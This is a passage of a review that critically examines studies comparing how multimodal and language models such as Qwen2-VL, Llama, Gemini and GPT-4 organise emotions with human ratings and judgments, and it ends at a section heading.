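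Du and colleagues call the task unconstrained because the prompt mentions no emotion categories and no scales such as valence. But the model describes each clip's emotional effect in writing before it chooses. If it has just written that two clips are frightening and the third is funny, those descriptions nearly determine its choice. The map may therefore depend a good deal on the emotion words the model tends to use. Running some trials without the descriptions would show how much.

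Qwen2-VL at first strongly tended to pick the last clip. With the first prompt, worded for pictures of objects, one position drew 47.2% of the choices instead of about a third. Two rewordings did not remove the bias, including one that told the model to ignore the order. The choices divided almost evenly among the three positions once the prompt asked for the descriptions first, then showed the videos, and only then asked which was different. This is a fairly weak check, since a model that chose at random would also pass it. A more convincing test would be to show the same three clips in every order and see whether the model kept picking the same one.

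The captions given to Llama also had a problem, because the people who wrote them had already interpreted the videos. Each clip had 20 captions by online workers who had watched it, and every trial used one of them at random. Suppose a clip shows a man kneeling in front of a woman on a beach. A worker who writes "a man proposes to his girlfriend" has already interpreted much of the scene, and has probably settled which emotion it evokes. Llama's map therefore shows how a language model interprets emotional scenes after a person has described what is happening in them, whereas Qwen2-VL had to infer what was happening from the frames. The two models also differ in size and developer, so vision is only one of several possible causes of a difference between their maps.

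### From choices to coordinates

To turn the choices into a map, Du and colleagues used sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), which Zheng, Hebart and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for human judgments of objects. An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item as a point in a space. SPoSE gives each clip i a list xᵢ and uses the lists to predict which two clips in a trio the chooser will keep together. The probability of keeping i and j together, and so of rejecting k, is

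P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where xᵢ·xⱼ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

For example, suppose a map has three components, which stand for fear, amusement and excitement. A climber slipping on a ledge is at (2, 0, 0.5), a snake in a kitchen drawer is at (1, 0, 0), and a baby laughing at a dog is at (0, 2, 1). The inner product is 2 for the climber and the snake, 0.5 for the climber and the baby, and 0 for the snake and the baby. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and they add up to 10.04. So the chooser keeps the climber and the snake together and rejects the baby with a probability of 7.39/10.04, or about 0.74. It rejects the snake with a probability of 0.16 and the climber with a probability of 0.10.

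The computer starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It maximises

Σ log P(observed choice) − λ · Σ‖xᵢ‖₁

where ‖xᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in clip i's list. If the model did reject the baby, the trial adds log 0.74 = −0.31 to the first sum. If it rejected the climber, the trial adds −2.31, and the fit would improve if the snake and the baby moved closer together. The second term is a penalty that pushes small numbers to zero, so each clip ends up with only a few components. λ sets how strong the penalty is.

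The size of the coordinates matters as well as their pattern. If every coordinate in the example doubled, the inner products would be 8, 2 and 0, and the probability of rejecting the baby would rise from 0.74 to 0.997. The model therefore chooses consistently when a clip has large coordinates.

SPoSE also allows no negative numbers, which makes a component easier to read because a clip either has some of it or has none. But a scale with two ends, such as valence, needs two components, one for pleasant clips and one for unpleasant ones. Llama's map has this split, with one component correlating with human valence ratings at 0.61 and another at −0.77. A method that builds a map from separate parts may suit categories better than scales. This possible bias is a caveat to Du and colleagues' conclusion that the models organise emotion mainly by category.

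### A human benchmark computed from ratings

In the first version of the study, Du and colleagues calculated the human choices from ratings that Cowen and Keltner had collected, rather than asking people to make seven million choices about emotional videos. For each trio of videos, they computed the cosine similarity between the ratings of every pair and counted the video outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They did this once with the 34 category scores and once with the 14 scales, which produced two human maps.

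A rule like this can choose very differently from a person. Suppose all the raters ticked only joy for one clip, only amusement for another and only disgust for a third. No two clips share a category, so all three similarities are zero and the rule gives no basis for picking the odd one out. Almost anyone would pick the disgusting clip. Real clips are less extreme, because raters could tick several categories, but the rule still doesn't take into account that joy is more like amusement than like disgust. That likeness can affect its choices only through clips where raters ticked both joy and amusement.

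On the 14 nine-point scales, cosine similarity can make opposite emotions look alike unless the scale midpoint is first subtracted from each rating. Without that step, the rule would sometimes keep two opposite clips together.

In the map built from category ratings, 28 of the 30 components correlate above 0.95 with a single category from the original questionnaire. This is evidence that SPoSE works, since it recovered a structure the researchers already knew. But it also means that the map largely reproduces the questionnaire, so it can't show how people would arrange the clips if they could compare them however they liked.

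Du and colleagues also compared 22 models with these calculated choices, using the two highest-rated clips for each emotion, or 66 clips after removing duplicates. The models ranged from 25 million to 671 billion parameters. Some were image classifiers that cannot answer questions, so the team calculated their choices from the similarity of their internal features. Larger models agreed better with the human benchmark, and Du and colleagues also report benefits from multimodal training and from fine-tuning on empathy data. They corrected the scores for the reliability of the human choices. But those choices were calculated by a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer for the same trio, so their reliability does not measure how much people disagree.

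The revision partly fixes this. Du and colleagues collected 30,000 choices from 100 people, or 300 each on average, and measured how well a range of models agreed with those choices, relative to the human noise ceiling. The revised abstract gives no figure for this agreement, and supports its claim of a human-like geometry with correlations between the maps and the older ratings. So the main claim does not yet rest on the most direct evidence of whether the models choose as people do.

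The new choices are enough to test whether a model tends to reject the clip that people reject. They are far too few to build a human map of 2,180 clips, which have about 2.4 million pairs. They would also be useful for checking the calculated benchmark. If people often reject a different clip than the rule does, then some of the differences between "human" and model maps in the first version were really differences between the rule and the models.

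### How well the maps predict the choices

Du and colleagues chose 30 dimensions because adding more did not noticeably improve the predictions. They ran SPoSE ten times from different random starting points and found largely the same components each time.

Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL's map on trios they had not used to fit it. The map captured 91.59% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in the choices not due to the model's own inconsistency. They estimated that inconsistency by giving the model the same trios 20 times and recording how often it repeated its answer, so the noise ceiling is based only on the model's answers, not on people's. The result shows that 30 numbers per clip summarise Qwen2-VL's choices well, but a model that sorted the clips by colour could do equally well on this test.

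In a second test, Du and colleagues predicted the similarities among the 66 highest-rated clips and compared them with similarities measured from a separate set of trials. The correlation was up to 0.85 for Qwen2-VL. They describe this as generalising to unseen stimuli, but the clips had already appeared in the trials SPoSE was fitted to, because it can't place any others. These clips were also the clearest examples of their emotions, so the correlation might well be lower for more ambiguous ones.

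### Do the maps separate emotion categories?

To test whether the maps group clips by emotion, Du and colleagues labelled each clip with its highest-rated human category. They kept the 27 categories with at least ten clips and averaged the positions of the clips in each. They left out one clip at a time and checked whether its category was among the three with the nearest averages. This was true for 72.43% of clips in Llama's map and 70.14% in Qwen2-VL's, compared with 11% for three random guesses.

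The map built from human category ratings scored 98.58%, but this test is nearly circular because the labels being predicted come from the same ratings. The score is best treated as an upper limit, not as evidence that people are 26 points better than Llama at sorting emotional clips.

The 70% figures are more informative, since neither model saw the ratings during the task. Both models' groupings of the clips clearly follow human emotion categories. It is harder to tell how much of this grouping is based on emotion, because emotion and content overlap in these videos. Both maps have a component that Du and colleagues name adoration, and the clips that score highest on it show cute animals. In Qwen2-VL's map, the strongest correlation between a component and a human rating is 0.79, for craving. A component that only detected food might correlate with the craving ratings about as well.

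Horikawa and colleagues faced the same overlap in their brain study. To separate content from emotion, they had people label the clips for content such as cats, sports and indoor scenes. Researchers could easily calculate odd-one-out choices from those labels alone and build a map from them. If that map also put the right category among the nearest three 70% of the time, the models' scores would be weak evidence that their maps capture emotion.

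### What the 30 components represent

To name the components, Du and colleagues correlated each one with the human ratings on all 34 categories and 14 scales. They counted a component as interpretable if any of these 48 correlations was above 0.1, and nearly all components qualified. This threshold is very low, because a correlation of 0.1 means that the rating accounts for 1% of the variation in the component.

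A correlation above 0.1 probably reflects some real relationship, because with 2,180 clips the largest of 48 correlations would be about 0.05 by chance. But a component can be slightly related to sadness ratings without being about sadness. The table counts how many of the 30 components in each map pass stricter thresholds, using the absolute values of the correlations that Du and colleagues list.

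| Best correlation with a human rating | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL | Human scales | Human categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| At least 0.2 | 18 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| At least 0.3 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen2-VL's map does about as well as the map built from people's ratings on the 14 scales, so a map with few strong correlations can still be human-like. The two models differ most clearly at 0.2, where 12 of Llama's components fail, compared with five of Qwen2-VL's. A component that fails may still capture something consistent in the model's choices, such as a kind of scene, but we can't tell what it is from the human ratings. In the revision, Du and colleagues report the share of components that pass at several thresholds, which is a clear improvement.

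The components that pass easily are often quite specific. Qwen2-VL has one for triumph (0.50), one for nostalgia (0.56) and one for both aesthetic appreciation and calmness (0.67 and 0.59). Llama has one for sadness (0.58) and one for both romance and sexual desire (0.73 and 0.70). Qwen2-VL also has a joint component for romance and sexual desire, plus a separate one for each.

Du and colleagues cite that last difference as a sign that visual training allows finer distinctions, and add that Qwen2-VL identified anxiety in extreme sports where Llama missed it. Their own list gives less support to the second example, because Llama also has a component labelled anxiety, excitement and fear. Its correlations with those emotions are 0.45, 0.49 and 0.40, compared with 0.40, 0.37 and 0.32 for the Qwen2-VL component.

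### Mixtures of categories and scales

According to Du and colleagues, the most important finding about the maps is that both models mix emotion categories with scales. They classed 15 of Llama's components and 13 of Qwen2-VL's as mixed, meaning that each component's labels included at least one category and one scale. For example, one Qwen2-VL component correlates with fear (0.36), safety (−0.36) and control (−0.35). They argue that this hybrid structure supports Cowen and Keltner's semantic space theory and reconciles the category and dimension accounts of emotion.

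The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the counts, because of how the components are labelled. Each component gets the three ratings it correlates with most as labels, but a label is dropped if its correlation is at least 0.1 lower than that of the label above it. A component whose highest correlation is 0.12 is unlikely to have a gap that large, so it nearly always keeps all three labels. With three labels instead of one, it is more likely to include both a category and a scale. Nine of Llama's 15 mixed components have no correlation as high as 0.2. One of the nine is labelled triumph (0.06), amusement (0.05) and identity (0.05).

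The mixed components in Qwen2-VL's map are stronger, with ten of the 13 reaching 0.2. But even a strong mixed component does not establish a hybrid code. People rate frightening clips as unsafe and out of control, so a component that represented only fear would also correlate with low safety and low control. A researcher could test for this by comparing clips that are equally frightening but differ in how much control the people in them have. If the component's value changed with control, it would represent more than fear.

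The claim that categories are the main organising principle is better supported, although SPoSE may favour it. Judging by the listed labels, 17 of Qwen2-VL's components involve only categories and none involves only scales. For Llama, 11 involve only categories and four involve only scales. SPoSE can also produce components that correspond to scales, as many did when Du and colleagues applied it to choices calculated from the 14 scales. A more likely source of bias is the prompt, which asked the models to describe each clip's emotional effect in words first.

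The models' maps are also simpler than those derived from human ratings. Du and colleagues tested how few components per clip each map needed to keep 95% to 99% of its accuracy in predicting choices. Llama's map needed 3 to 4 and Qwen2-VL's 1 to 4, while the human category map needed 7 to 10 and the human scale map 6 to 9. They conclude that the models' representations are more compressed than people's.

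For some clips, then, a single component is nearly enough, which is more like giving the clip one label than a blend of emotions. This does not fit well with the emphasis on mixtures. The penalty in SPoSE does not explain the gap between the human and model maps, because Du and colleagues set λ higher for the human maps (0.004 and 0.005, compared with 0.0025 for the models), which should have made them sparser. But the human choices were calculated from ratings by a rule that counts even the smallest difference between two clips. A person or model choosing directly is less consistent, and this noise tends to hide finer distinctions. People's own odd-one-out choices might therefore also need fewer components than the calculated ones.

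### Clusters and isolated components

To see how the components relate to one another, Du and colleagues linked components whose values across the clips correlated above 0.2, then used a standard algorithm to find groups of linked components. All four maps had a group for highly arousing negative emotion, whose components had their highest values for clips such as car crashes and horror scenes. This group is the clearest structure that the models share with both human benchmarks.

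Other groups are harder to interpret, partly because the researchers had to name them. They named one group, which they found in both models, "Affective Dissonance", for clips that mix reward with threat. But three of its four components in Llama's map correlate most strongly with valence, adoration and amusement, which sounds more like ordinary pleasure.

In Llama's map, 14 components had no links, compared with one to four in the other maps. Du and colleagues suggest that this fragmentation reflects Llama's lack of contact with the visual world. Another possibility is that SPoSE used some of these components only to fit irregularities in the choices. There would be little reason to expect such components to correlate with anything, and for nine of the 14, the highest correlation with any human rating is below 0.2.

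They also point out that Llama has no group for erotic content or for achievement, and infer that a model trained only on text cannot grasp such concepts. This does not follow, because a group needs at least two linked components and a model can represent a concept with one. Llama puts romance and sexual desire into a single component, which matches the human ratings for both emotions more closely than any component in Qwen2-VL's map. It also has a component for triumph (0.38), but that component is not linked to any other. On this evidence, Llama clearly represents both areas but makes fewer distinctions within them.

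### Heat maps and edited videos

Correlations can't show which part of a video a component responds to, so Du and colleagues tried two more methods. Both use CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text.

For the first method, Du and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict a clip's 30 numbers from CLIP's visual features, then used heat maps to show which regions of a frame contributed most to a chosen component. The heat map for Qwen2-VL's fear component highlighted a hand pierced by an arrow in one clip, and the heat map for its adoration component highlighted a child on a slide.

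The heat maps for Llama were often nearly the same as those for Qwen2-VL, although Llama never processed the frames. CLIP processed them, and the linear model had learned which of CLIP's features go with high values on Llama's components. If clips with explosions score high on one of those components, the linear model will pick out the explosion whether or not Llama has learned what an explosion looks like. Du and colleagues take the similarity to mean that Llama had correctly inferred from text which visible objects caused each emotion, but the linear model could produce similar maps without that inference.

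The second method edits the videos. Du and colleagues trained a small network to convert a video's 30 numbers into CLIP's format, which an image generator (Stable Diffusion) can use as a prompt. They then changed one number, converted the new set and had the generator redraw the video frame by frame. Lowering the sexual desire component from 0.513 to 0.2 turned a runway model's underwear into a formal dress. Raising a component for fear and low safety turned a peaceful campfire into a scene of a vehicle leaping through flames.

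As a check, the researchers showed some of the edited clips to Qwen2-VL. Lowering the fear component of one clip from 0.857 to 0.2 had removed the explosion and dust, and the model described a peaceful sunset and reported no fear. Raising an anger component in another from 0.003 to 0.8 had turned its crowd into a riot, and the model rated the anger 9 out of 10.

These edits show that the components carry enough information about a clip's content to guide an image generator in a sensible direction, which correlations alone would not show. The edits could also help psychologists who need pairs of videos that differ mainly in emotion, and Du and colleagues propose using such pairs in brain scans. Human viewers would be a better check on the edits than Qwen2-VL, because the components came from Qwen2-VL's own choices.

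Du and colleagues go further and call the edits compelling evidence of a functional link, in which the components "actively *encode* and *influence*" the features that produce an emotional response. But the edits influence Stable Diffusion. They change nothing inside Qwen2-VL or Llama, and the 30 numbers are a summary that SPoSE computed afterwards from those models' answers. The same procedure should work with 30 numbers derived from human ratings, and nobody would conclude from the resulting videos that those numbers are separate parts of the raters' minds. In the revision, Du and colleagues describe the editing more cautiously, as a demonstration that the maps are useful. To find out whether Qwen2-VL itself uses anything like a fear component when it chooses, a researcher would have to look for one in the model's activations, alter it and see whether the choices change.

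## Agreement with people's ratings of videos and emotion words

Very few people have made odd-one-out choices about emotional videos, but many have rated them. Asanuma and colleagues used two existing collections of ratings to test whether multimodal models can predict what viewers feel. For one collection, they could also measure how well people agree with one another, which gives a human score to compare with the model's.

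### Gemini and the Japanese raters

That collection comes from a brain-imaging study that Naoko Koide-Majima and colleagues published in 2020. It contains 550 clips with sound, about 15 seconds long on average, from genres such as horror, comedy and romance. In all, 166 Japanese viewers rated the clips for 80 emotions. Each viewer rated only one or two emotions, and each emotion had four raters. Someone assigned "disgust" watched every clip while moving a mouse to show, from 0 to 100, how well that word matched their own feelings.

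A clip's 80 numbers therefore come from several people, none of whom reported the whole set of reactions. The two human groups that Asanuma and colleagues aligned blind are also composites, each made up of two of the four raters for each emotion. The same person could be in one group for disgust and in the other for satisfaction, and this overlap may have raised the human scores slightly.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, received the same clips with sound. The prompt, in Japanese, asked it to estimate how strongly people might feel each emotion, so its answers were predictions about viewers rather than reports about itself. Asanuma and colleagues usually ran the prompt up to three times per clip and averaged the answers.

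| | Two human groups | Gemini and people | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation per clip | 0.313 | 0.374 | about 0.01 |
| Correlation between structures | 0.859 | 0.558 | about 0 |
| Clips matched to themselves | 16.36% | 2.36% | 1.0–1.2% |
| Clips matched within category | 66.18% | 50.5% | 17–19% |

Gemini's structure clearly resembles the human one, but much less than the two human groups' structures resemble each other. Blind matching correctly paired 13 clips between Gemini and humans, compared with 90 between the two human groups. About half of Gemini's matches fell within the right category, and random pairing within categories alone would give about five exact matches. Gemini's 13 is higher than that and than the roughly six from shuffled data, but the agreement beyond category covers very few clips.

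The agreement also varies between clips. On the 100 clips whose ratings Gemini predicted best, 17% matched themselves, compared with about 5% for shuffled data. Asanuma and colleagues point out that some rise was inevitable because they picked these clips for their good agreement. Even so, Gemini seems to arrange some emotional scenes much as people do and to misplace others badly.

### Why Gemini seems to outdo people on single clips

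Asanuma and colleagues describe Gemini's per-clip correlation of 0.374 as higher accuracy than people typically reach with one another. But Gemini's reference was less noisy, because it averaged all four raters of each emotion, while the reference for each human group averaged only two.

We can estimate how much this matters. If two pairs of raters correlate at 0.313, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of all four a reliability of about 0.48. A model's expected correlation with a reference grows with the square root of the reference's reliability. Against only two raters, Gemini would therefore score about

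0.374 × √(0.313/0.477) ≈ 0.30

which is slightly below the human figure. The estimate is rough, because the published correlations are averages over 550 clips. But it suggests that Gemini predicts a pair of viewers about as well as another pair of viewers does.

The same arithmetic also explains why Gemini falls so far behind people on overall structure. A perfect model could reach about √0.48 = 0.69 on single clips and, using the corrected reliability of 0.92 for the human structure, about 0.96 on structure. Gemini reaches 54% of the first limit and 58% of the second, so it does about equally well on both relative to these limits. It falls behind people on structure because human agreement rises from 0.31 on single clips to 0.86 on structure.

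One likely reason for that jump is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose one person rating calmness scores nearly every clip high and another scores nearly every clip low. Their habits distort each clip's profile, which lowers the per-clip correlation. But the distortion is similar for all clips, so it has less effect on which clips are alike. Random errors also partly cancel when a distance combines 80 ratings.

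Noise therefore explains little of Gemini's shortfall on structure. Its mistakes are probably more systematic than people's. If a model makes the same mistake on every clip of a certain kind of scene, averaging more runs doesn't correct it, and those clips are all placed near the wrong ones.

### Three models on the Cowen and Keltner clips

Asanuma and colleagues repeated the comparison on Cowen and Keltner's silent clips and added two models, the small open model Molmo-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini again received whole videos. The added models could not take video, so they received six still frames per clip.

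| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Molmo-7B | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation per clip | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.21 | about 0 |
| Correlation between structures | 0.555 | 0.486 | 0.229 | about 0 |
| Clips matched to themselves | 1.69% | 0.80% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
| Clips matched within category | 54.6% | 45.8% | 20.3% | 15.6% |

There is no human column because the public data contain only averages over all raters, so it is hard to say how good a structural correlation of 0.555 is. It is almost identical to Gemini's 0.558 with the Japanese raters, although the clips, the language and the list of emotions differ.

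Gemini's per-clip correlation is much higher here than in the Japanese data. Asanuma and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini estimates these clips more accurately. But these clips had 9 to 17 raters each, compared with four per emotion in the Japanese data, and less noisy human ratings would raise the correlation even if Gemini were no more accurate.

The low rates of exact matching depend on how thorough the search was. Asanuma and colleagues ran it from 10,000 random starting points for the 550 Japanese clips but only about 200 for the full set of more than 2,000, where each run takes much longer. The search may well have missed better matchings in the larger set. Molmo's ratings gave exact matches for six of 1,973 clips, and the shuffled ratings gave five of 2,184, so there is no real evidence that Molmo matches individual clips better than chance.

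The models also answered a slightly different question from the human raters. A human score is the share of people who ticked an emotion, while the models rated its intensity from 0 to 9. If everyone ticks amusement for a mildly amusing clip, its human score is 1, but a model that judged the intensity correctly would give it a low number. Asking a model many times whether it would tick each emotion would be closer to the human task, but Asanuma and colleagues judged this too expensive.

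### Scenes that need context

To find out what the models get wrong, Asanuma and colleagues looked at the 25 clips in each collection that Gemini predicted best and the 25 it predicted worst. A single frame was often enough to identify the emotion in the best-predicted clips, which included a needle piercing skin, two small dogs playing, and a woman with long black hair and a white dress moving eerily towards the camera.

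One of Gemini's worst predictions was for a clip of a sports player whose teammate ignores his offer of a high-five while other players exchange high-fives in the background. Viewers mostly reported awkwardness, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. In another clip, someone sledding down a snowy mountain narrowly avoids a car. Viewers mostly felt relief, but Gemini's highest rating was for amusement. A third clip shows a man kissing a pregnant woman's neck and then pushing her hard against a wall several times. Viewers reported negative emotions, while Gemini gave high ratings for "romantic" and "sexy".

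Asanuma and colleagues conclude that Gemini relies on surface features and misses context. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they chose them as typical cases and do not count how many of the failures fit it too. Some other badly predicted clips were also unclear to people, such as a fragment of a film trailer with a couple in a decaying city. For such clips, a low correlation may simply reflect disagreement among the raters.

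The context failures could also have either of two causes. Gemini may have detected that the teammate ignored the high-five but failed to infer awkwardness, or it may not have detected that at all. Only the first would be a gap in its emotion concepts. Researchers could tell which by describing the scene to the model in a sentence. If it then answered "awkward", the problem would be in how it processes the video.

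Clips that people described with bodily terms such as "heart-pounding" were also difficult. Asanuma and colleagues suggest that a model may need signals from a body, such as heart rate, to predict these reactions. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people seldom write about such sensations, so the training data contain few examples. Further training on suitable examples would help decide between the two, because closing the gap this way would show that a model can predict these reactions without bodily signals.

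### The same model by another measure, and newer models

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 date from early 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. No one seems to have published a repeat of the blind matching on any of these newer models.

The closest follow-up, Suominen's (2026) master's thesis *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, used the same version of GPT-4.1 on different videos. The model rated 48 emotions and related scales for two sets of 234 and 120 videos, using eight frames from each video and a transcript of any speech. Its emotion structure correlated with the human one at 0.84 for the first set and 0.88 for the second, whereas Asanuma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.486 for the same model.

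Asanuma and colleagues compared distances between clips, while Suominen compared relations between emotions, treating two emotions as close if the same videos scored high on both. Each of these relations is calculated from more than a hundred videos, so errors about single videos tend to average out. The emotions also mostly formed one pleasant and one unpleasant cluster, so a model that tracked little besides valence could score well.

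The thesis also makes a stricter comparison, across two different sets of videos. The human structures from the two sets correlated at 0.93, as did GPT-4.1's. These correlations were higher than those between the human and GPT-4.1 structures for the same videos. GPT-4.1's structure therefore seems close to the human one but consistently a little different.

Suominen's per-emotion scores, like those of Asanuma and colleagues, compare the model with the average of a larger group of people than the human baseline uses. In the first set, GPT-4.1's median correlation with the average of ten people was 0.65, while the median correlation between two groups of five was 0.62. By the calculation above, GPT-4.1's correlation with the average of five people would be about 0.59.

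As a check, Suominen gave the same tasks to a more recent model, xAI's Grok 4.1. On 300 images, the structure of its ratings correlated with that of people's ratings at 0.75, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4.1. That test covered only eight ratings, or 28 pairs, but it suggests that newer models are not necessarily more human-like.

Benchmarks with newer models mostly test whether a model gives the right answer about each item. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, on the emotions that material expresses and evokes. The models did better at naming emotions than at judging valence, arousal or dominance (whether a person feels in control or overwhelmed). Dominance was the hardest. The best score for evoked emotion was 54.38%. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5.1 on both the most common emotion that people report for a picture and the full spread of emotions they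 report. A model could score well on either benchmark even if its emotion geometry were quite unlike ours.

### Maps of emotion words

Videos test both perception and knowledge of emotion. Using emotion words instead removes the perceptual part and makes the task quick enough to give to people directly. In *Mapping 99 emotion terms with GPT4 prompting reveals nuanced semantic conceptual structure*, Han and Watanabe (2026) gave 89 people and GPT-4 the same task. In each trial, they placed three emotion words on a grid so that words with similar meanings were close together. This gives three distances per trial, whereas an odd-one-out choice identifies only the closest pair.

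The researchers started with six emotion words. People and GPT-4 both grouped joy with surprise, and put anger, fear, disgust and sadness in another group. The distances between words were also strongly correlated between people and GPT-4, according to *Asking AI to Draw a "Map of Emotions"* (2026), an account from the researchers' own institute, the National Institute for Basic Biology.

Han and Watanabe also tried word embeddings, an older technique that computes a position for each word from text. These put joy in the same group as anger. A plausible explanation is that such methods learn from which words appear near each other, and both words appear in sentences about strong feelings. Not every statistical summary of text therefore reproduces people's arrangement of emotions, and GPT-4 captures part of that arrangement that this simpler method misses.

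Six words are still an easy test. Joy is the only clearly pleasant one, four are clearly unpleasant, and the main uncertainty is where to place surprise. A system that represented only valence would produce the human grouping if it rated surprise as mildly pleasant.

The researchers then had GPT-4 arrange 99 words, which would be impractical for people because 99 words form 4,851 pairs. The words again fell into two main clusters, which differed in pleasure and dominance. Within the clusters, arousal now separated excitement from serenity and rage from sadness. Arousal had hardly appeared with the six words, since sadness is the only one of them that is usually calm.

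The institute suggests that some disagreements between theories of emotion may come from which words each study used and how many. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims about models. But there is no equivalent of the larger map for people, so the evidence of similarity to people comes only from the six words. Han and Watanabe also say that they studied the meanings of words, and that GPT-4's map is not evidence that the model experiences emotion.

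### Similar ratings, different structure

A model can match people's average ratings well and still arrange the individual items differently. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, looked for this in 240 short sentences, 40 each of emotional, plain, idiomatic, funny, sarcastic and slang. Half were altered to remove that quality. For example, "Max eagerly unwrapped a mysterious gift" became "Max quietly wrapped a mysterious gift". Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as how sentimental or concerning it was, which 211 students answered on a ten-point scale.

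For what they call surface agreement, Bollepally and colleagues averaged the ratings over all sentences of one kind and correlated the human and model averages across the 40 questions. For structural agreement, they ran RSA on the individual sentences. With the more detailed of two prompts, the overall results were:

| | Surface agreement | Structural agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
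| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The clearest case is Mistral, which nearly matches Gemma on surface agreement but is well behind on structural agreement. Bollepally and colleagues found that agreement on averages can hide disagreement about individual sentences. They also infer that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because both columns come from the same ratings and neither involves the models' internal activity.

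Part of the drop from the first column to the second is also expected, because averaging over many sentences removes noise that remains in the distances between single sentences. Two groups of students agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.85 on structure, so GPT-4's 0.64 is moderately lower than human agreement.

Emotional sentences were among those on which models and people agreed most, and idioms were among those on which they agreed least. Bollepally and colleagues attribute this to explicit cues. "Jake twirled with joy at news of his dream job" names the emotion, whereas the separate words in "bite the bullet" don't hint at the phrase's meaning. Models might therefore do worse on emotional sentences that leave the emotion unstated, which are closer to the ignored high-five.

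Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. Across three Gemma models of 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, structural agreement on the intact emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31, while agreement on sarcasm rose to 0.71. There were only 20 sentences of each kind, so these changes could partly be due to chance.

### English and Korean speakers

The human structure described so far is an average over the people who took part, and it can differ between languages. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025) asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotion concepts. The two groups' similarity structures had a rank correlation of 0.72. Both separated the concepts mainly by valence, but they often differed in which concepts were closest to each other. In English, unhappiness was closest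 to despair and hopelessness, while in Korean it was closer to anger and exasperation. English speakers also rated guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated the same pairs in both languages. The table shows how well their answers correlated with each group's.

| Model and prompt language | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
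| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Even with Korean prompts, both models stayed closer to English speakers than to Korean speakers. They moved a little towards the Korean structure, so they had some access to it. Kwon and colleagues take the result as evidence that the dominant training language shapes the models' concepts whatever language they answer in. They plan to test models trained mainly on Korean, which would check this.

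The size of the gap is uncertain because the concepts were chosen in English first, and 25 translators agreed on the Korean word only about two thirds of the time on average. Some differences may therefore come from comparing words that are not quite equivalent.

The Korean ratings may also be noisier. Korean speakers gave middling similarity ratings to unlikely pairs such as boredom and horror, or envy and relaxedness. This could reflect a real difference in concepts, but inattentive raters would produce the same pattern. Noise would lower the Korean ratings' correlation with everything, including the models. The study gives no noise ceiling for either group, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from noise.

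### What averages hide

People who share a language also differ in how they rate emotion. *Beyond Text* (2026) reports raters' agreement on emotion in recorded dialogues, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.680 for valence but only 0.304 for arousal and 0.271 for dominance. Language models' predictions were also much better for valence than for the other two.

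Low agreement can mean that raters were careless or that they reacted differently. Averaging treats both as noise. Suppose half the viewers of a cliff dive feel thrilled and the other half feel sick with fear. On average, the clip is rated moderately exciting and moderately frightening, though no viewer felt that way. A model that predicts this average will score higher than one that perfectly reproduces a single viewer's reactions.

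Suominen's results fit this picture. On 96% of the scales for the first set of videos, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human average better than a typical single person did. Much of that advantage arises because one person's ratings are noisy and idiosyncratic, while GPT-4.1's were averaged over ten runs. The result therefore doesn't show that the model understands emotion better than most people do.

None of the video studies shows whether models can represent an individual's map of emotions. In the Koide-Majima data, no one rated more than two emotions, so there is no complete individual map to compare with, and Cowen and Keltner's public ratings are averages across raters. To test this, a researcher would need to have a few people rate hundreds of clips on every emotion, and then check whether a model could learn one person's map from part of their ratings.

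What people feel can differ from what others think they feel. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* used texts for which both the writer and outside readers had labelled the writer's emotions, and GPT-4 agreed more with the readers. A similar difference may explain some of the gap between Gemini and the Japanese raters in Asanuma and colleagues' study, because the raters reported their own feelings while Gemini estimated what people in general might feel. Having another group of people predict other viewers' reactions would show how much of the gap this explains.

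## Emotion structure inside the network's layers

Odd-one-out choices, ratings and word placements are all answers, and two models can give the same answers while organising emotions differently inside. One model might compute how pleasant and how intense a scene is and derive all its ratings from those two numbers, while another might have memorised a separate profile for every kind of scene. If both rate a funeral as sad and a birthday party as joyful, we can't tell from those ratings which model is which. But their ratings might well differ on a scene unlike anything in their training data.

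To look for such differences, researchers compute a geometry from a model's activations, usually those of an openly available model.

### From a comment to a map

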